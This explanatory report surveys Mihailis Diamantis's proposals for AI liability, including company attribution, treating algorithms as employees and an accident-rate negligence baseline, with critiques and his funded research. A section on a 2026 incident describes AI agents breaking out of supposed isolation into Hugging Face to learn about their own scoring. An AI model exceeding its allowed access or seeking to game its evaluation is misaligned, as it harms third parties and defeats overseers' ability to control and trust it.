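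Diamantis concedes that his test assumes a corporation is behind every significant algorithm, a limit that no account of fault would remove. The test would be "of little help" with an algorithm that ran under nobody's control and for nobody's benefit. He leaves that problem for later and says that legal personhood for algorithms may then seem less far-fetched, though in 2017 he and his co-authors wanted to ensure that artificial entities never became persons. A more ordinary difficulty arises when a developer releases software for anyone to copy, because the developer cannot shut down or modify the copies. Whoever runs a copy can, but that may be a private individual, whom corporate law does not cover.

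Some writers on AI safety would require AI systems themselves to follow the law. They think liability for the people who deploy AI will either fail to keep it within the law or do less good than a direct requirement. They have a point about prevention, because damages come after the harm, and the threat of them does little to deter a company that could never pay for a very large harm. But an AI system that breaks the law cannot pay a fine, so in practice the requirement would fall on the people who build and run it. Courts would still need something like Diamantis's test to decide which of them to hold responsible.

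### Algorithms as employees

In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) uses the same two conditions to make a larger claim. He calls an algorithm an "employed algorithm" if a company substantially controls it and derives substantial benefits from it. He argues that if such an algorithm causes civil or criminal harm, the company is liable just as if the algorithm were a human employee.

Diamantis's proposal would spare courts from building a new set of rules. They already have rules for when an employer is responsible for what an employee does, and plaintiffs and prosecutors could use the same rules for software. A company's liability would also depend less on whether it gave a job to a person or a program. Diamantis says that some companies are already automating quickly to limit their liability. Tara Brady, who discusses his proposal, cites a 2025 survey in which almost 40% of companies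 aimed to replace parts of their workforce with AI. The figure doesn't show why they wanted to do so, and saving on wages is an obvious possible reason.

The 2021 article called respondeat superior a very poor measure of fault. If the law treats software just like an employee, that problem returns, and a careful company is liable for its rogue algorithm. Crimes that require intent pose a further problem, because an algorithm has no guilty mind to attribute to the company. A court would have to either pretend that it had one, which is the sort of "science fiction" Diamantis wanted to avoid in 2019, or go back to the company's own state of mind. The second option seems better. It keeps the familiar rules for deciding whose act it was and uses the inferential approach for fault, but it loses some of the simplicity that makes the employee model attractive. Civil claims for carelessness raise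 the separate question of how careful an algorithm has to be.

Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, asks what any model of this kind should achieve. If a typhoon causes damage, the victim bears the loss, and if a person does, that person may have to pay. Algorithms fit neither pattern, but a person or company connected to them could usually be held responsible. Diamantis's criteria include good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and support for programming values such as explainability, the ability of people to understand why a system did what it did. He finds that most available models fail on these criteria.

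His own employee model would be relatively easy to adopt, since judges created respondeat superior and could extend it. But it gives companies little extra reason to make their software's decisions explainable, because they would be liable however well they could explain them. A separate inquiry into fault would give them more reason, because a clear record could help show that they had been careful.

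Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, offers a simpler rule, under which any person or company that deploys an autonomous machine is liable for the harm it wrongfully causes in the course of deployment. This rule covers private individuals and avoids arguments over how much benefit is substantial. But it is a theory of civil wrongs, not crimes, and unlike Diamantis's 2021 test, it needs a new legal category for machines, as agents that are not persons.

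### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the evaluation scored them. The application of Diamantis's tests to this case is this report's, not his.

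OpenAI designed the agents and could modify them or shut them down. The break-in shows that its control was imperfect, but an employer's control over its staff is imperfect too. It is less clear whether OpenAI benefited, because it presumably gains from testing its agents but gained nothing obvious from the break-in. If a general benefit from the agents is enough, as it was for Uber, the break-in was OpenAI's own act.

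Whether OpenAI also intended it depends on which of Diamantis's proposals a court follows. If hundreds of employees had worked together to break into another company's computers, they would clearly have meant to. A court that treated the agents as employees could attribute the same intent to OpenAI. But respondeat superior also requires an intent to benefit the employer, and the agents might not have had one, since looking for information about one's own score is more like cheating in a staff appraisal. If a court replaced that requirement with the benefit condition, OpenAI could be worse off than if human employees had done the same thing.

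Under the inferential approach, jurors would consider how OpenAI had isolated the agents, what warnings it had and how it responded. They might well find that OpenAI had been reckless or careless, but they would have little reason to think it wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. That seems the more sensible result, and it would probably rule out a conviction for a crime that requires intent.

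California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Because this claim concerns OpenAI's own precautions, the state may not have to prove that the agents' acts count as OpenAI's.

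## A negligence standard for AI, and views on risk and regulation

Even if a court treats the conduct of a company's software as the company's own, a victim who sues for negligence still has to show that the conduct was careless. With a human driver, the court asks what a reasonable driver would have done, but the right question for software is much less clear. *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposed an answer that relies on accident statistics. Diamantis posted a first version of the article in October 2023.

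He rejects the two obvious comparisons. Comparing software with people would set too low a bar, because software can and should do better than people at many tasks. Comparing it with other software is often impossible, because there may be too few similar programs to show what is normal. He would therefore put people and software together. An algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than everyone, human and AI, who does the same kind of thing. The baseline is

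total injuries ÷ total activity,

where a court might measure activity in miles driven, for example. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Miles (millions) | Injuries | Injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early years: human drivers | 90 | 180 | 2.0 |
| Early years: AI cars | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| **Early baseline** | **100** | **190** | **1.9** |
| Later: human drivers | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
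| Later: AI fleet A | 80 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Later: AI fleet B | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| **Later baseline** | **100** | **115** | **1.15** |

In the early years the AI cars are well below the baseline, so their maker owes nothing. Later, people drive as they did before, but AI cars do most of the driving and the baseline has fallen to 1.15. Fleet B is safer than human drivers and would have passed easily in the early years, but it is now negligent, and its maker has to pay for the injuries it causes.

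### What the standard would encourage

Diamantis claims three advantages for the standard. It gives courts a baseline even when there are very few comparable algorithms, because they can also use the human record. It becomes more demanding as algorithms improve and spread. It also gives companies a reason to release "all and only algorithms that make us safer overall".

The arithmetic supports the claims about the gap and the rising demands, but the claim about safety needs qualifying. If fleet B's cars replace human drivers, they injure fifteen people instead of twenty over 10 million miles, so the roads are safer, yet the maker is liable. If they replace fleet A's cars, they injure fifteen instead of ten. The baseline is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether fleet B makes people safer. A company may also release a car that fails the test if it expects to earn more than it will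 pay in damages.

Using an average has other odd results. Once AI does all the driving, one fleet might injure 1.00 people per million miles and its only rival 1.01. Despite this small difference, the first maker would owe nothing and the second would owe damages for every injury, whereas under ordinary negligence law everyone can meet the standard of care at once.

The average also includes unreasonable people. Suppose drunk drivers in the early years cover 2 million of the 90 million human miles and cause 60 of the 180 injuries. The other drivers injure about 1.4 people per million miles. A new AI fleet that injures 1.5 people per million miles would pass, although it is more dangerous than the average sober driver.

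Diamantis mainly argues against strict liability, which does not depend on fault. He thinks strict liability and strict regulation both dampen innovation and put domestic companies at a disadvantage in the international technology race. For example, the early AI cars in the table injure ten people over a distance in which human drivers would have injured twenty. Under strict liability, the maker pays for the ten injuries and gets no credit for the ten it prevented, so it might keep the cars off the road even though they are safer than human drivers.

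On the other hand, strict liability rewards a company for every further injury it prevents. Under Diamantis's standard, a maker at 1.0 with a baseline of 1.9 has no such reason to improve, unless its rivals might catch up, and the victims bear the cost of their injuries. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, takes the opposite view from Diamantis and treats liability as a way for regulators to sort companies. It mentions a $243 million case that Tesla lost in August 2025 because a court found Autopilot defective. Under Diamantis's standard, Autopilot's overall injury rate would have mattered more than what went wrong in that one crash.

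### Victims and the choice of comparison

In *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI* (June 2024), Corporate Crime Reporter asked Diamantis about a self-driving car that malfunctions and kills someone. He agreed that there would be no liability if the system causes fewer accidents than the baseline.

This differs greatly from ordinary negligence. A driver who runs a red light after thirty years without an accident still has to pay the person she hits, because the court judges what she did on that occasion. Diamantis would judge the algorithm by its whole record. That makes sense if the aim is to reduce accidents, but it is hard to justify to the victim. It also fits poorly with his earlier argument that liability is fair when the people who bear its cost also share in the company's profits. An industry fund for victims would ease the problem without changing the test for negligence,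 though companies would then pay for accidents that were not their fault, as they do under strict liability.

Counting injuries also ignores how bad they are. A fleet that breaks ten wrists has the same rate as one that kills ten people. A court could keep a separate baseline for deaths, but deaths are too rare for it to judge a new fleet quickly. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports a rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2024. At that rate, the expected number of deaths in a new fleet's first 10 million miles is about 0.12. Having none would show very little, and a single death would put the fleet at more than eight times the national rate, though that might be bad luck.

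The result also depends on what counts as the same activity. Say an AI fleet operates only on motorways and injures 1.0 people per million miles. It would pass if the baseline were 1.9 for all driving, but fail if it were 0.8 for motorways alone. Motorways seem the fairer comparison here, but lawyers could also argue about weather, time of day and the age of the cars. Each narrower category has fewer accidents, which makes the baseline less reliable.

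Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks the problem is much worse for general-purpose AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI assistant that runs a household and malfunctions, burning the house down. No group of people does that job, so there is no human accident rate to use for comparison. Comparing the assistant with other AI systems raises further questions, such as whether they need the same design or computing power, and whether to count only the model or also the software other companies have built around it. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to answer these questions.

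He also describes a problem that arises even in a narrow field. If nearly all competent doctors use the same AI model to diagnose an illness, the model's error rate is almost the same as the profession's, so the model cannot count as negligent, however many mistakes it makes. Under his formula, a system that does nearly all of an activity more or less sets its own baseline. His standard works best while people and several competing systems do the same measurable job, as in driving, and gets weaker if one system takes over.

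### Liability after the harm, or rules before it

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for holding AI developers liable, partly because, unlike strict liability, it can take account of an AI system's benefits to people other than its developer. But he would have courts ask whether the developer was careful in building and releasing the model, rather than whether the model itself behaved reasonably.

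Suppose, for example, that a model tells someone a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer gave it a bad database. The model may have behaved sensibly in relying on the database, but that should not excuse the developer. Ramakrishnan would also let victims take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if they prove that a model clearly malfunctioned. If courts applied this rule to cars, the victims of a safer-than-average fleet would have a chance of compensation that Diamantis would deny them.

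Neither approach works well for rare catastrophes. There is no useful accident rate for something that has never happened, and by the time there is one, the harm is done. Damages also do little to deter a company that could never pay them, and Ramakrishnan adds that a company already facing ruin might take more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. An essay in Noema argues that in a near miss, where an AI system reveals a dangerous fault by doing limited damage, ordinary compensation covers only that damage and not the much larger risk the developer took.

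Liability can also discourage companies from looking for risks, because whatever they find may help someone sue them. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is particularly serious for advanced AI, since the companies that build it hold most of the knowledge about it. He considers remedies such as extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose harm, and personal liability for directors whose companies cause a catastrophe without having employed independent evaluators. He doubts these would be enough. He thinks the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, and must give independent parties the power to check that they do.

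Ramakrishnan had been more optimistic about liability in September 2024, when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In 2026 he wrote that such capabilities were "now emerging". His argument is a strong one against relying on any form of liability to prevent the worst outcomes. It does not rule out using Diamantis's standard for traffic accidents, because a company can pay for those and the data are good.

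### The 2024 interview and what AI wants

Diamantis gave his fullest public comments on those outcomes in the June 2024 interview. Corporate Crime Reporter asked him about "p(doom)", the probability that AI, if it becomes smarter than people, will kill everyone on purpose or by accident. He gave no figure, but said the probability is "very, very high" if AI is unregulated and falls as regulation and liability rules improve. He compared AI with medical research, which can lead to biological weapons, and with nuclear energy.

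He expected the number to fall very soon because even the United States was moving towards legislation. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish plans for guarding against catastrophic harm, as Ramakrishnan notes. Unlike a negligence standard, these laws apply before anything goes wrong.

The interviewer pointed out that Diamantis wanted regulation but had also written that strict regulation goes too far. Diamantis replied that regulation is a balancing act. Too many design rules, or too much liability, would reduce the good that AI can do and might also let countries unfriendly to the United States or to democracy take the lead. This is a reason to avoid rules that greatly slow companies down, but a weaker objection to lighter rules, such as a duty to disclose dangerous capabilities. It also does not explain how liability imposed after harm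 occurs would reduce a very high risk of extinction.

Despite that high number, Diamantis doubted that AI would turn on people by itself. He argued that power makes people despotic because they are greedy and want to subjugate others, and that AI has no such weaknesses. In his view, AI probably wants data and might also want energy, but if it killed everyone it would lose its source of data and in effect destroy itself. It does not want to subjugate or destroy people unless they tell it to, so people and AI need not compete unless people decide that they should. He worried more about military AI, because its developers build it to destroy. His negligence standard would help little there, since a weapon that injures people may be working as intended.

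The obvious reply is that AI could do enormous harm without wanting power. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. It has nothing against people, but they are made of useful material and might switch it off. Diamantis mentioned the paperclip machine in the interview, just before he argued that AI lacks human weaknesses. His argument does not address this example, because the machine lacks those weaknesses too.

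The things he thinks AI might want do not guarantee safety either. People also need energy, so a system that wanted a lot of it could compete with them. A system that needed data from people would have a reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily to leave them free. He had also written that AI behaves in unexpected ways by design, so it is hard to be sure that it will be destructive only when told to be. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, apparently to learn about their own scoring, did not need to want to dominate anyone. The absence of human greed is therefore not much reassurance, though none of this shows that a catastrophe is likely.

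Diamantis had already used the paperclip machine to introduce students to AI law in "AI and the Law: Can Legal Systems Help Us Maximize Paperclips and Minimize Deaths?", a chapter he wrote with Rebekah Cochran and Miranda Dam for a 2022 textbook on technology ethics. The title describes much the same balance he defended in the interview, between the technology's benefits and its harm to people.

He does not seem to have given another estimate of catastrophic risk in 2025 or 2026. His CV lists a talk called "AI Wardens" for the London AI and Humanity Project in November 2025 and two forthcoming encyclopaedia entries, one on criminal responsibility and AI and the other on corporations and AI.

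### Privacy audits and the search for benchmarks

In the interview, Diamantis said that states would probably be the ones to adopt his standard, partly because they already collect much of the accident data it needs. Few other kinds of harm leave such a clear record. He named price-fixing, discrimination in hiring and lending, and chatbots that reveal personal information as harms that AI was already causing. Many victims of these harms may never find out about them, and a court can't judge a violation that no one has detected.

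He works on this problem at Iowa's SPARTA laboratory, which brings together computer science, law and social science. The computer scientist Rishab Nithyanand has led the lab since 2018, and Diamantis joined him in 2023, sharing the title "Head Honcho". The lab's subjects include privacy audits, which check whether an organization handles personal data as the law and its own policies require. In *Bringing transparency and compliance verification to the online data ecosystem*, SPARTA describes the aim as detecting violations automatically, without access to the internal workings of the systems it examines.

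With Nithyanand and two other colleagues, Diamantis published a 2024 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* on how to automate these "closed book" audits. Another paper that year, for a computer science conference, presented an open dataset of privacy policies that experts had labelled with regulations in mind, so that software could help check large numbers of them. These outside audits could reduce the advantage companies have in court from holding most of the evidence. They are less useful for injuries, where a victim also has to prove what caused the harm.

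The National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, has supported his work with two grants. The earlier one, about $300,000 for 2023–25, was for teaching law to computer science students. Diamantis and Nithyanand already taught a privacy course open to both law and computer science students, but most of its students were graduate students. Brookins (2024) reported that they planned to write material for core undergraduate courses and set up a lab outside class, where students would learn to detect privacy violations and work with law students. They also planned to measure how the students performed, though no results seem to be public yet.

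The later grant, for 2025–27, is to develop an American alternative to the EU's AI rules. Diamantis's CV lists it at $350,000. His partner on the project is Supreeth Shastri, a computer scientist at the University of North Texas who used to teach at Iowa. According to the NSF abstract, they will work out the legal basis for a negligence standard, develop benchmarks for three uses of AI and compare the approach with the EU's AI Act. The three uses are self-driving vehicles, health care and cybersecurity, according to *Supreeth Shastri* in The North Texan.

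Shastri told Voice of Denton that Europe holds companies responsible unless they can prove otherwise (*UNT Researcher Collaborates on AI Accountability Framework*). This describes the AI Act poorly, since the Act mainly regulates how companies develop and use AI and does not decide who pays after an accident. A fair comparison would therefore have to consider both how many accidents each approach prevents and what it costs companies.

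The project also changes the standard from the 2025 article, in which the baseline depends on how often injuries happen. According to the grant abstract, the researchers will also adjust the baseline for the social value of what the AI does. This would let a court be more lenient with, say, a risky system that finds cancers other methods miss. The adjustment brings the standard closer to ordinary negligence, in which courts weigh an activity's benefits against its dangers, but makes it less simple than counting injuries per mile.

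The three uses are a good test of how far the idea extends. Self-driving cars suit it well. In health care, the researchers will have to deal with Ramakrishnan's example of doctors who all use the same model. Cybersecurity may be the hardest, because it has no obvious equivalent of a mile driven and the number of successful attacks depends partly on how hard the attackers try. The grant runs until September 2027, and the researchers do not seem to have published a benchmark yet.
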